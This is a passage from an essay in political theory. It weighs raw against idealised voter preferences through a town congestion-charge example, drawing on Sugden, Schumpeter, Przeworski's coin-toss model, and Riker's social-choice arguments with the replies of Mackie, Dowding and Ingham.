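In their main argument, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also everything Sunstein and Thaler ask for, including Einstein's intelligence, perfect self-control and every published fact. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But those facts may not settle how much health matters compared with pleasure. If they don't, he has no reason to rank either option above the other, and he is still drawn, like Joe, to whatever is at the front of the counter. He breaks no rule of reasoning by choosing it, so his choice can change with the display too. If a rational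 person must have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and the director would learn nothing about Joe from it.

Purifiers therefore assume what Infante and colleagues call an inner rational agent, a reasoner with complete and consistent preferences inside a faulty psychological shell. Consistent choices need a psychological explanation just as much as inconsistent ones do, and the existing explanations give no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

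*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent, by treating rationality as whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. This answers the charge of bad psychology but doesn't help much with the mugs, since a student could make her valuations fit by changing either one. In *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he only partly agrees with the purifiers.

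Some choices are plain errors, though. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs, a household that picks a more expensive one has made a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Ruth's belief about the private operator is an error of this sort, but correcting it doesn't settle how she would vote. She would still have to weigh the cost of driving against the air outside her grandson's school. If that is like weighing cake against fruit, there may be no answer that a fully informed Ruth was bound to give, even though the statistician's model will produce a figure for her.

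### Sugden's alternative

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, would stop looking for a person's true preference. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018) he argues that it is in each person's interest to have more opportunity rather than less, whether or not her decisions reveal well-ordered preferences. On this view, a counter with cake and fruit serves Joe better than one with only fruit. If he takes the cake on Monday because it is at the front, he has got what he wanted that day. Sugden addresses his argument to citizens rather than to a benevolent planner. A citizen who knows that her choices vary with the display might still want the officials who act for her to respect them.

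In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends putting opportunity before welfare and before particular ingredients of well-being such as health. The economist Christian Schubert objects that people sometimes want fewer options because they are trying to become a different kind of person. For example, a man who is learning to eat well may be glad if the cafeteria stops selling cake. Sugden replies in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that such wishes are less common than Schubert suggests. *Taking psychology seriously* treats Sugden's proposal as a step in the right direction that still draws too little on psychology. Sugden's criterion does not determine where the cafeteria director should put the cake, but it rules out her claiming that she is only carrying out Joe's real wishes.

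### Voting for other people

Sugden comes closer than most economists to defending raw preferences, but his argument about the cafeteria does not carry over easily to voting. Joe's choice of cake leaves the woman behind him free to take fruit, but if the 595 win, everyone in the town has to live with the traffic. Mill regarded a vote as power over other people, which is how he could defend each person's freedom to run her own life and also propose extra votes for the educated.

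The grounds for anti-paternalism are weaker here. Ruth is the best judge of her own knees, but she has no special knowledge of the lungs of people in the next street. Paternalism may be wrong because it takes over a decision that belongs to someone else, but whether Ruth's neighbours may drive through the centre for free was never her decision alone. Sugden's criterion doesn't settle the matter either, because free driving gives motorists an opportunity and takes one away from people who want to cross the road with a pushchair. Christiano and Waldron would say that Ruth is still entitled to an equal share in the decision, but that is a claim to take part in governing other people, not a claim to be left alone.

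One reply is that officials can be paternalistic towards a whole population. Suppose all 1,000 voters want to go on swimming in a river without lifeguards, and vote to keep it open. The regional government closes it for their own safety. Each person voted on what the others could do as well, but nobody wanted the river closed, and the government acted only for the good of the people it overruled. The closure is paternalistic even though they expressed their wishes by voting.

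The vote on the charge is harder because the town is divided, and because the people who vote for free driving are not always the people who suffer from it. Say that 300 of the voters live in the centre and breathe the fumes, and 700 live on the outskirts and do not:

| | Live in the centre | Live on the outskirts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the charge | 175 | 420 | 595 |
| For the charge | 125 | 280 | 405 |

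Ruth is one of the 175. If the regional government imposes the charge so that she can breathe cleaner air, it overrules her for her own good. If it imposes the charge for the sake of the 125, it protects them from something they voted against, which is no more paternalistic than a law against factory smoke. The 420 opponents on the outskirts cannot object that the government is protecting them from themselves, because other people will breathe the fumes they are voting for.

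Drivers from the outskirts may have a different complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls paternalism impure when it restricts more people than it protects, as when a government bans cigarette manufacturing to protect smokers who accept the risk. If the government charges these drivers solely to benefit Ruth and the other 174, it makes them pay for protection that Ruth and the others have refused.

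Officials usually have several reasons at once, and one regional councillor may be thinking of Ruth while another is thinking of the 125. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, notes that when people act together for different reasons it becomes harder to say whether the action is paternalistic, and he takes this as some reason not to call actions paternalistic at all. The account in Grill (2015), *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons*, is easier to use here. It holds that antipaternalism prevents certain facts from counting as the reasons they would otherwise be. The regional government would have to disregard the health of the 175, and an anti-paternalist would have no objection to the charge if the health of the 125 and the other effects on people who want it were enough to justify it.

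Someone who prefers the 560 to the 405 because ignorant votes harm other people is therefore not a paternalist, and a defender of raw preferences needs a different answer to her. The presumption holds against officials who want to overrule a majority for its own good. The officials should first give people the information they lack, and if people still vote the same way, the officials' confidence that they know better is not enough to justify overriding them. But the presumption does not give the 595 a right to decide what the 125 will breathe. If they may decide that, it is for some other reason, such as that the town must do one thing or the other and needs a way to choose.

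## Schumpeter and Przeworski on elections as a method

A town that must either charge drivers or let them in free needs some way to choose, even if nobody can show that one choice is right. Minimalists, who treat democracy as a way of choosing and removing rulers, value elections mainly for meeting this kind of need. Joseph Schumpeter gave the best-known version of this view in 1942, in two chapters of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* called *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy* and *Another Theory of Democracy*. He had a low opinion of most political preferences, so he is an unlikely ally for anyone who wants to count them as they are. Adam Przeworski later adopted his definition and defended it by arguing that elections let people settle conflicts without killing one another.

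### No common good that argument can reveal

Schumpeter attacks what he calls the classical doctrine of the eighteenth century. It holds that there is a common good, which every normal person can come to see through rational argument, and that the people elect representatives to carry out the will that follows from it. On this view, anyone who disagrees must be ignorant, stupid or acting from an antisocial interest. A believer in this doctrine would prefer the 560 to the 405, because the statistician removed the ignorance and so brought the town closer to what everyone would agree on.

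Schumpeter replies that people want different things from their society and that argument cannot settle these differences. Some Americans want their country to arm itself and fight for what it thinks right all over the globe, while others want it to work out its own problems, and a compromise would only spoil both policies. Even people who share a goal can disagree about how to reach it, as people who all want good health disagree about vaccination. He concludes that informed opinions do not converge, so there is no common will for representatives to carry out. The statistician's figures fit this conclusion, because 440 of his fully informed voters still oppose the charge.

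Waldron argues from much the same disagreement to equal votes, but Schumpeter does not. The only possible justification Schumpeter sees for the rule that everyone counts for one is the Christian belief that all souls have equal value.

Schumpeter argues that votes can have results nobody likes even when all the voters know what they want, and that on most national questions they do not know what they want. He is answering a democrat who might give up the idea of a common good and say that elections simply carry out whatever citizens happen to want.

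### The Concordat of 1801

Schumpeter uses the religious settlement that Napoleon imposed on France to show how voting can fail people with definite wants. The Revolution had left the church in chaos. As First Consul, heading what Schumpeter calls a military dictatorship, Napoleon signed a concordat with the pope in 1801 and added the "organic articles" in 1802. These gave people freedom to worship while firmly upholding the authority of the state. He also reorganised and refinanced the Catholic church, and dealt with the delicate question of the "constitutional" clergy, the priests who had sworn an oath to the revolutionary constitution.

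Schumpeter finds it hard to see how democratic politics could have produced Napoleon's religious policy. The church still had many enemies, who would never have conceded so much to it. Fervent Catholics were gaining strength, but they would have demanded more and could not have dealt so firmly with the pope. The peasants wanted their priests, churches and processions more than anything else, but the fear that powerful bishops would endanger the Revolution's land settlement would have paralysed them. Schumpeter thinks the most likely outcome of a democratic attempt was deadlock or endless struggle. Yet each group could accept from Napoleon what it could not have offered of its own accord, and the policy helped to make his government almost universally popular.

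Schumpeter concludes that government by the people will often fail to provide government for the people, if that means results that satisfy them in the long run. His evidence has weak points. The French never held the vote that he thinks would have failed, and a dictatorship's popularity is hard to judge when its opponents have good reason to keep quiet. Even if he is right about 1801, Napoleon's subjects had no peaceful way to remove him when he did things they liked less.

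The Concordat is still awkward for a defender of the 405, because Schumpeter's defence of it rests on wants the French actually had, not on what they would have wanted had they been wiser. The case therefore counts against the binding claim, that a government must do what the count favours, but not against the input claim. A council that imposed the congestion charge in the hope that residents would come to like it would be following Napoleon's example. It would be betting on what residents will actually want next year, whereas the statistician estimates what they would want if they knew everything.

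### Shoes, cigarettes and foreign policy

Schumpeter approaches the question of whether voters have definite wants by considering shoppers. Shoemakers' campaigns for attractive footwear may partly explain why people want shoes, but he says the want is still genuine. At any given time it is definite and extends to particular kinds of shoe, and long experience of wearing shoes has removed much of the irrationality that once surrounded it. In a note he adds that a consumer is irrational if she fails to act sensibly on the wish she has, whatever an observer thinks of the wish. A factory girl may crave nothing but finery, and then her spending on it may be perfectly rational, even if a professor takes it as proof that advertisers have fooled her. Sugden's defence of Joe and his cake is similar.

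Schumpeter treats a want as genuine if it exists independently of current attempts to manufacture it, even if past propaganda helped to form it. He admits that this line is difficult to draw and will not serve every purpose. Suppose a parking company's advertisements turned Ruth against road charges. Her opposition seems genuine if she saw them ten years ago, but not if she saw them last week. It is hard to see why the date should matter so much, unless she has since had a chance to find out whether the advertisements were true.

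Such chances to learn from experience matter a great deal in the rest of Schumpeter's argument. A picture of a pretty girl cannot keep up the sales of a bad cigarette for long, he says, because smokers find out what the cigarette is like. The public can rarely try out a war or a foreign policy in this way, and when it can, the effects are harder to interpret. So people lose their sense of reality as they move from their households and jobs to national affairs. They have phrases, daydreams and grumbles about these matters, but nothing that amounts to a will. He compares the citizen to a member of an unworkable committee, "the committee of the whole nation". She spends less disciplined effort on a political problem than on a game of bridge, where her mistakes lose her points at once.

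Schumpeter does not think more information would cure this. In his example, a lawyer studies his brief carefully but reads the political claims in his newspaper without using any of that skill, because he bears no responsibility for what comes of them. Schumpeter finds political ignorance, if anything, more shocking in educated people than in uneducated ones. He also expects little from lectures and discussion groups, since "people cannot be carried up the ladder". He offers no measurements for either claim. If he is right, though, there is reason to doubt the mini-public and Mill's extra votes for the educated, as well as the raw vote.

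Where voters have no firm will, groups with an agenda can shape one and, within wide limits, even create it. Schumpeter calls the result a "manufactured will". Politicians, businesses and idealists justify their policies by the will of the people, though that will is largely the product of their own slogans and selected facts. They use advertisers' methods with fewer checks, and the same worry now extends to persuasion by AI systems. Schumpeter grants that nobody can fool all the people all the time, but he finds little comfort in this, because a decision made while people are fooled may change events permanently.

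The congestion charge is a poor example of the problem, because Schumpeter makes partial exceptions for local affairs and for measures that directly affect people's money. On local affairs, he says, a grocer or workman can have a rationally defensible view without stepping out of his own world. He says voters respond promptly and rationally to measures that affect their money, although he also calls them corrupt judges of such issues and often bad judges of their own long-run interests. So the haulier has a genuine will about the charge, and so does Ruth if she drives. A referendum on joining a military alliance would be a much better example.

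Schumpeter does not revere even the genuine wants that people have in their own small field. He says these may strike others as narrow and selfish, and that it may not be obvious why politics should defer to them or count each person's equally. He grants that anyone who does choose to worship at their shrine will "at least not find the shrine empty", because these wants are real.

### Democracy as competition for votes

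In the classical doctrine, voters decide the issues and then choose representatives to carry out their decisions. Schumpeter reverses the order, so that voters choose the people who will decide. By his definition, a system is democratic if politicians win the power to decide through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". Voters can also evict a government by refusing to re-elect it, but they normally have no other control over it.

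Politicians take the initiative in this struggle. The Liberal statesman William Gladstone had resigned his party's leadership years before 1879, when he roused Britain with speeches about Turkish atrocities. Several of the party's leaders disapproved, but after the party won a decisive victory the next year, they had to accept him as leader again. The voters had accepted a politician's bid, which on Schumpeter's account is what voters normally do. Their genuine wants still matter, because politicians look for them. The unemployed may want benefits for decades without effect, until some party leader sees that the idea could win votes and adds it to his programme.

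This supports the 405 less than its defenders might hope, because Schumpeter's voters choose governments, whereas the count in the town decided an issue. He would expect one candidate for mayor to promise the charge, another to promise free driving, and the winner to govern until the next election. Some residents would vote for the winner because of his views on schools, even though they disagreed with him about traffic.

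But in that election the clerk would count every ballot without asking how the voter had made up her mind. Schumpeter's theory doesn't require a test of quality, since foolish votes can pick a winner as well as wise ones, and it treats the manufacture of voters' will as a normal part of the process. He therefore supports counting votes as people cast them, but gives no reason to revere the preferences behind them. The political scientist William Riker later defended a similarly modest view of elections by studying what voting rules can and cannot show. Neither the theory nor the definition explains why people who lose an election should accept the result.

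### Keeping the peace with a coin

Przeworski (1999), in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, takes from the philosopher Karl Popper the claim that only democracy lets citizens get rid of governments without bloodshed. He argues that the power to change governments prevents bloodshed because the losers expect to win some day. He imagines that a coin, possibly biased, picks the government. On heads the incumbents stay and on tails they leave. The winners take the larger share of whatever the government controls, up to a constitutional limit, and the losers get the rest. When the term ends, the winners must toss the coin again.

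Choosing the government by coin toss removes most of what people usually like about elections. Nothing the government does affects its chances of staying in office, so it has no electoral reason to behave well. Yet both sides may still follow the rules. The losers would do better this term by rebelling, but waiting is better for them overall if they have a good enough chance of winning later and would gain enough when they do. The winners would like to cancel the next toss, but that could provoke a fight that would hurt them more than a period in opposition.

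Przeworski's condition is that each side must expect more from continuing than from fighting. He gives no numbers, so the discount factor and the figures that follow are an added illustration. Let x be the winners' share in each term, and e the chance that the incumbents win the next toss. The discount factor d says how much a gain next term is worth compared with the same gain now. V_W is then the value of being a winner, and V_L the value of being a loser:

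V_W = x + d[eV_W + (1 − e)V_L]

V_L = (1 − x) + d[(1 − e)V_W + eV_L]

Each equation adds a side's share this term to the discounted value of its prospects. Adding the two gives V_W + V_L = 1/(1 − d), which is 10 when d is 0.9. Subtracting the second from the first gives V_W − V_L = (2x − 1)/(1 − d(2e − 1)). If the winners take 0.7 each term and incumbents have a 60 per cent chance of staying in office, V_W − V_L is about 0.49 and V_L is about 4.76. Raising that chance to 95 per cent increases the difference to about 2.11 and lowers V_L to about 3.95.

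Now suppose that rebelling is worth 4.5 to the losers, allowing for the damage from fighting and the risk of defeat. They receive 0.3 this term whether the incumbents' chance is 60 or 95 per cent, but they accept the result in the first case and rebel in the second. They start to rebel once the chance passes about 83 per cent. Incumbents who want to keep a 95 per cent chance can still avoid a rebellion by taking no more than about 0.595 of the total. Przeworski likewise argues that incumbents who can rewrite the rules may restrain themselves if fighting would do both sides enough harm.

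Przeworski argues that even if fear of rebellion keeps the peace, the two sides cannot replace the coin toss by dividing everything according to their strength, because no contract can cover every situation. A dictator who decided whatever the contract left open could use that power to weaken his opponents, and the contract would then no longer protect them. So the parties write what they can into a constitution and let the remaining power change hands.

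None of this requires anyone to count preferences. Waldron conceded that he had to explain why voting is more respectful than tossing a coin, and this argument doesn't help him, because tossing a coin would keep the peace too.

### Learning who would resist

According to Przeworski, voting gives people information about one another, which a coin toss cannot do. He calls this "flexing muscles". If everyone is equally strong and equally armed, the side with more votes would probably win a fight. The losers learn that rebellion would probably fail, and the winners learn how much resistance they would meet if they cancelled the next election or took too much. He cites Condorcet, the author of the jury theorem, who thought societies had adopted majority rule to put authority where the force was, not to avoid error. Dictators do not get this information from elections, so they need secret police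 to find out who would mutiny and against what.

Only people's actual preferences show how much resistance a policy might meet. In the town, 595 residents oppose the charge and might refuse to pay, block the road or vote the council out. The statistician's model has only 440 opponents. A council that relied on it would be unprepared for the 155 or more opponents whom the model counts as supporters, and who will be no less angry when the bills arrive. The council could not rely on the mini-public's 54 per cent either, because only the few members who changed their minds have become any easier to govern.

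Ruth's mistake about the private operator does not make her vote less useful for this purpose. The council needs to know whether she will resist the charge, even if a false belief is the reason. It would also help to find out why, since telling her the truth may be cheaper than fining her.

This is minimalism's strongest support for the input claim, but it has limits. A ballot records that Ruth is against the charge but not how strongly, so the count cannot distinguish 595 people who would grumble from 50 who would chain themselves to the barriers. A survey that asked about strength of feeling would tell the council more. A council that knew about all 595 opponents could still impose the charge if it judged that they would soon give in. It has a reason to respect the numbers only if it must face the same people at another election.

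For Przeworski, the losers of an election accept the result because they would lose a fight and may win the next election. He does not claim that they have a duty to obey. He rejects the view that taking part in a vote obliges people to obey the result, and says he knows of no evidence that it makes them comply. Waldron's Californian voter, by contrast, accepts a speed limit he disagrees with because most people in the state want it.

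### When force does not follow numbers

Przeworski concedes that votes stop predicting who would win a fight once professionals with technical equipment do the fighting. He then makes the weaker claim that votes still reveal people's passions, values and interests. That would explain why governments worry when extremist parties gain support, but not why the larger side should get its way, because a smaller side backed by the army would now have the better chance in a fight.

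He also accepts that elections keep the peace only under some conditions. Using data on twentieth-century regimes, he put the expected life of a democracy at about eight years in countries with an income per head below $1,000, in 1985 international dollars, and about eighteen years in countries between $1,001 and $2,000. No democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, at $6,055. In a 2026 interview, Selcuk Gultasli's *Professor Przeworski*, he names Thailand as the only exception since then, at a slightly higher income.

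Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held more than two thirds of the seats in the legislature, which fits the idea that losers need a real chance of winning. But income mattered far more than anything else, so the form of government explains only part of the peace in rich democracies.

Elected leaders who weaken their opponents without abolishing elections are a harder problem for the model. In *How Democracies Fall Apart* (2025), an interview with Patrick Iber that the news site Bianet excerpted in Turkish, Przeworski says such leaders caught political scientists unprepared. Most had assumed that citizens would act against a government that openly violated the constitution, and that governments would foresee this and hold back.

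The figures above show how the assumption can fail. Suppose the incumbents control the media and harass the opposition, and over several years raise their chance of staying in office from 60 to 95 per cent. By the end, rebellion may be worth only 3.5 to the losers instead of 4.5. They will then accept 3.95, which they would have fought over at the start. The country stays peaceful, but its elections no longer give anyone much chance of removing the government. Przeworski told Gultasli that opponents face this difficulty in practice, because protests soon after an election look undemocratic and later ones may come too late. He still sees no worldwide crisis of democracy, pointing to the defeats of such governments in Poland and Hungary, but he thinks democracy is in danger in the United States.

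### Peace without equal liberty

Przeworski accepts that a peaceful arrangement can be unfair. In an interview for the podcast Democracy Paradox, *Adam Przeworski Asks Who Decides What is Democratic* (2025), he says the biggest disappointment is that democracies do not reduce social and economic inequality. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* (2024) he discusses a French law that severely restricted the rights of non-citizens already living in the country. He calls the law racist and repulsive, but more than 70 per cent of French survey respondents supported it. On the minimalist conception, whatever voters decide is democratic as long as they remain free to choose and remove their governments.

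He defines democracy this narrowly for a practical reason. People who attach different values to democracy quarrel over what it requires, and this can keep them from uniting against a government that is taking away their power to remove it. In Poland in 2023, several opposition parties formed an alliance by agreeing to leave abortion, the main issue dividing them, until after they had won. Others prefer a broader definition. The political scientist Maya Tudor, interviewed in ECPS's *Prof. Maya Tudor* (2026), holds that there is no democracy without substantial liberal rights.

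Maria Paula Saffon and Nadia Urbinati (2013), in *Procedural Democracy, the Bulwark of Equal Liberty*, also defend democracy by its procedures. They object that minimalists leave out equal liberty, the equal freedom to take part that gives the procedures their value, not that minimalists ask too little of the results. Schumpeter is easy to criticize on this point because he says explicitly that he does not define democracy by the extent of the franchise. His first full example of a prime minister, an office he thinks is as old as democratic government, is the younger Pitt, who took office in 1783, when most British adults had no vote.

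Przeworski's model has a similar gap. With the figures used above, a side that can never win office receives 0.3 every term for ever, which is worth 3. If it is so weak that rebellion would bring it only 2, it will comply, and the stronger side doesn't need to offer it anything more. The 60 members of the religious community whom Martin wants to bar from voting could not fight the other 940 residents, so the town could take away their votes and stay at peace.

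Przeworski would call this undemocratic, since citizens must be free to choose their governments. He also holds that the capacity to choose governments has value in itself. He needs that second claim because the need for peace gives the town a reason to listen to people only if they could cause trouble. In *Kelsen and Schumpeter on Democracy* (2022), he reads both as holding that majorities stop short of tyranny only when minorities would otherwise refuse to follow the rules. If Ruth always pays her fines, the town has less need to know what she wants. Saffon and Urbinati can say that the town owes her a vote anyway.

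## Riker on what a count of preferences can show

Once the town has given Ruth a vote, someone still has to interpret the total. Schumpeter thought that on most national questions voters have no firm will for a count to measure. William Riker (1920–1993), who taught at the University of Rochester, argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that a vote cannot show what the people want, even if every voter knows exactly what she wants.

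Riker compares two readings of a vote. On the populist reading, a vote reveals the will of the people, which ought to be policy. Pierre Lemieux, reviewing Riker's book for the Cato Institute, quotes the other half of the doctrine: "the people are free when their wishes are law". Populism here is a theory of what voting means, not a style of politics. On the liberal reading, which Riker prefers, a vote only lets people remove officials, and the result doesn't have to express anything.

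Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, points out that these are two interpretations of the same ballots. He also finds two kinds of populism in the book, strong and weak. A strong populist believes there is one correct way to combine people's preferences into a common will. A weak populist admits that there are several reasonable ways, but holds that once a town adopts one, whatever it produces is the people's will.

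### Nine voters and three winners

Suppose nine people choose a mayor from three candidates, and rank them like this:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Who wins depends on the rule:

- Under plurality voting, the candidate with the most first choices wins. A has four, C three and B two, so A becomes mayor.
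- In a run-off, B drops out and her two supporters turn to C, who beats A by five votes to four.
- Under pairwise majority voting, each candidate faces each of the others in turn. B beats A by five to four and C by six to three. A candidate who beats every rival in this way is called a Condorcet winner.
- The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. B scores 11, while A and C score 8 each.

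None of the nine is confused, misled or undecided, and none changes her mind between counts. A is the favourite of more voters than either rival, yet five of the nine like her least. B would beat either rival one-on-one, but is the favourite of only two voters. Riker calls such results arbitrary. Dowding explains that he means we cannot say they reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that they are random or unpredictable. Real elections may produce such results too. Lemieux suggests that Theodore Roosevelt might have beaten each of his opponents one-on-one in the American presidential election of 1912, which Woodrow Wilson won.

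The two rules that use the whole of each ranking both elect B, so a strong populist might say she is clearly the people's choice. But those two rules do not always agree, and pairwise voting sometimes produces no winner.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Three councillors are choosing between a charge for drivers, free driving, and a ban on cars in the centre. Omar wants less traffic but fears that a ban would ruin the shops, so he ranks the charge first, free driving second and the ban last. Priya thinks that either everybody or nobody should be able to drive in, not just those who can pay, so she ranks free driving first, the ban second and the charge last. Lena wants as few cars as possible, so she ranks the ban first, the charge second and free driving last.

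Omar and Lena prefer the charge to free driving. Omar and Priya prefer free driving to the ban. Priya and Lena prefer the ban to the charge. Whatever the council does, two of its three members would rather it did something else, although each has a consistent ranking and a sensible reason for it. This is a majority cycle, and the chair can exploit it by choosing the order of votes. If free driving faces the ban and the winner then faces the charge, the charge wins. If he saves the ban for last, the ban wins, and if he saves free driving for last, free driving wins.

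The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He looked for a rule that would turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, and would meet these conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- The group's ranking is consistent. If it places X above Y and Y above Z, it places X above Z.
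- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- How the group ranks X against Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put Z.
- There is no dictator whose preferences always prevail.

He proved that no rule meets all five. Pairwise majority voting breaks the second, as the three councillors found. The Borda count breaks the fourth, which Dowding illustrates with an example adapted from the political theorist Gerry Mackie, Riker's most thorough critic.

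Nine people are going to a reception where the caterer will serve only one drink, chosen from beer, coffee, water, tea, milk and pop. The five from the Business School put beer first and coffee second. The four from the Law School put coffee first and beer second. If a first choice gets five points, a second gets four, and so on down to none for a sixth, beer beats coffee by 41 to 40. Then four teetotal theologians replace the lawyers. They also put coffee first, but they put beer last. Five of the nine guests still prefer beer to coffee, but coffee now wins by 40 to 25.

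Most people would side with the theologians, and Mackie thinks a good rule should be able to do the same. He therefore sees nothing wrong with breaking Arrow's fourth condition. Dowding replies by adding wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The Business School ranks them just below beer, and the theologians, who won't drink any of them, rank them at the bottom, below beer. Beer now wins the Borda count by 61 to 56, though the theologians will be just as thirsty as before. The result depends on how many options lie between beer and coffee on each list, which the caterer can change by adding drinks, and not on how much the theologians mind.

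Arrow's theorem does not show that all rules are equally good, and Dowding accepts that Mackie has persuasive arguments for the Borda count. But people who accept different arguments will adopt different rules, and there is no independent record of the people's will to check the winners against. This is a serious problem for strong populism. A weak populist can still say that the town has adopted a rule and that the result under that rule is the town's will.

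### Voting against one's own ranking

Riker replies to the weak populist that the ballots may not show what the voters want. Suppose the councillors vote first between free driving and the ban, then between the winner and the charge. If all three vote sincerely, the charge wins, which Priya likes least. To avoid that, she can vote for the ban in the first round, although free driving is her favourite. The ban then wins that round and beats the charge with her vote and Lena's.

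The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this can happen under almost any voting rule. If a rule chooses a single winner from people's rankings, and at least three options could win, then in some situation a voter can do better by misstating her ranking, unless one person dictates the result. The main way to avoid this is to leave the result to chance. If the council drew one ballot at random, as Waldron's critics might propose, no resident could gain by lying, because her ballot would matter only if it were drawn, and it would then decide the result by itself.

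The theologians can protect themselves in the same way. If they falsely rank beer below all the spirits, its score falls from 61 to 45 and coffee wins again. An official who saw only the ballots would conclude that the theologians prefer vodka to beer.

Riker concluded from this that manipulated results mean nothing and that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones". The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, objects that Riker treats a possibility as a fact. We can be fairly sure that Social Security, the American public pension, is very popular, even though somebody might in principle have manipulated the votes that support it. Dowding similarly argues that a man who did not catch what his wife just said cannot infer that he never knows what she says.

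Caplan is right that opinion polls can show whether voters prefer keeping a pension to abolishing it. Polls do less well when there are many versions of the pension, with different benefits and taxes, because majority preferences among the versions may form a cycle even when voters agree on having a pension. Riker's argument holds for choices of that kind, but not as a general claim that we learn nothing from voting.

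### What this does to the case for raw preferences

The nine voters have firm preferences, but those preferences still do not determine a collective will. People who want the town to count raw preferences therefore cannot argue that doing so reveals what "the people" want. In the vote on the congestion charge, 595 residents preferred no charge to the charge on offer. With only two options, May's theorem gives good grounds for letting the majority prevail. But the council had already chosen the two options on the ballot, and the vote does not show how residents would have ranked a lower charge or a ban.

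The other arguments for counting Ruth's vote do not need a collective will. Respect is owed to her and to each of her neighbours individually. The losers in Przeworski's argument need to know how many people would resist them, and they can learn that from a count even if there is no policy that "the people" favour.

Riker's argument doesn't help those who would replace raw preferences with better ones, either. Nine perfectly informed voters could have the rankings in the table. A statistician who estimated those rankings without error would still have to choose between plurality, a run-off and the Borda count to say what the public would want if it knew more, and each method could give a different answer. Anyone who calls the 560 "the informed will of the people" faces the same difficulty as someone who calls the 595 "the will of the people". Both figures look decisive partly because the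 question had only two answers.

### Whether cycles are common

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie argues that cycles, strategic voting and agenda control are too rare, too harmless or too easily fixed to matter to a theory of democracy. He examines each of Riker's historical cases and finds almost all of them mistaken. In the best known, on the American Civil War, Riker argued that Abraham Lincoln, who won in 1860 with about 40 per cent of the vote, would have lost to Stephen Douglas, and perhaps to John Bell, under other voting methods. He also argued that politicians had made slavery a prominent issue to break up the old coalitions. Mackie disputes Riker's account of this period in *Is Democracy Impossible?* and treats the analysis of 1860 as an error in *Democracy Defended*.

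Dowding calls this historical work the finest part of the book. Critics complain that Riker's school, with nearly 3,000 years of politics to search, had found only a dozen or so cases of a leader winning by manipulating the agenda. Mackie finds that in each case the manipulation did not happen or the evidence for it is very weak. Dowding mentions one good case that Mackie passes over. Charles Plott and Michael Levine steered a flying club's decision about which planes to buy by arranging the order of its votes. They could do this because they knew more than the other members, which suggests that sharing information protects a group better than a clever voting rule does.

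Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, thinks Mackie overstates his case. The surveys that find few cycles ask people about a short list of candidates or parties, whereas governments often choose from a continuous range, as when they set taxes or divide a budget. Suppose the town adopts the charge, and three districts of equal size vote on how to share each £100 it raises, each wanting as much as it can get:

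| Proposal | North | East | West | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £60 | £0 | £40 | Proposal 2, backed by East and West |
| 2 | £0 | £50 | £50 | Proposal 3, backed by North and East |
| 3 | £40 | £60 | £0 | Proposal 1, backed by North and West |

No other proposal would end the cycle, because under any division at least one district receives something, and the other two can gain by taking it and sharing it between them. Ingham cites theorems that extend this result to voters who like compromises. When the options differ in two or more independent respects, a Condorcet winner almost never exists, and where one does, a tiny change in preferences can remove it.

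Mackie had treated these theorems as refuted because groups in laboratory experiments reach stable decisions. Ingham replies that the experimenters designed the games so that every option would lose to some other, to see what committees do in that position. The groups eventually stopped voting, as the town's districts would, but a majority still preferred another option. A legislature can therefore look stable while its policies are open to the same complaint as the three councillors' choice.

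Even if Mackie is right about cycles, he has not dealt with the example of the nine voters, whose preferences contain no cycle. In *Empirical social choice*, a survey of work on Riker's programme after thirty years, Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014) accordingly treats cycles and results that change with the voting method as separate problems.

### Whether removals are arbitrary too

If election results are arbitrary, removing a mayor by election seems no less arbitrary. Coleman and Ferejohn (1986) raise this objection in *Democracy and social choice*, as does Mackie (2003) in the chapter *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*. Mackie says that Riker's liberalism amounts to the random removal of officials, and that Riker cannot justify it without appealing to the public good or the popular will, which Riker has rejected. In the example of the nine voters, if A is the sitting mayor, plurality voting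 keeps her in office and a run-off removes her.

Dowding answers that a result can be arbitrary in Riker's sense without being random. Riker wants to protect people from oppressive and inefficient rulers. That only requires bad mayors to be more likely than good ones to lose office, and a mayor who knows this has a reason to behave. If A takes bribes and all nine voters move her to the bottom of their lists, she loses under each of the four rules. When voters are more evenly divided about her, the choice of rule matters more.

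This is a good reply to the charge of randomness, but it leaves the liberal reading less independent of voters' shared judgements than Riker supposed. Voters must be able to recognise a bad mayor as bad, and more than a few of them must agree. Dowding notes that some systems are better than others at punishing bad mayors, so a defender of elections has to show that hers does punish them. She still doesn't need a complete ranking of policies by "the people", only a widely shared judgement that someone has failed.

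### Control without a single will

Ingham draws the more radical conclusion that Riker's doubts about a popular will, if sound, damage representative government more than they damage direct democracy.

Riker asks only that voters be able to remove their rulers, so Ingham imagines a rule under which they can. Everyone casts a ballot, and officials then roll a hundred dice. The incumbent loses only if a challenger has a majority and every die comes up six. Voters can remove the incumbent under this rule, but the incumbent has no reason to care what they want. Even if a majority could always remove an incumbent, Ingham says, they might have nobody better to choose. He describes a country in which only members of one privileged class stand for office, all sincerely committed to policies that most other people reject. Voters can replace any officeholder, but only with someone who will govern the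 same way. They therefore can't veto any policy, although Riker describes voters' power as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto".

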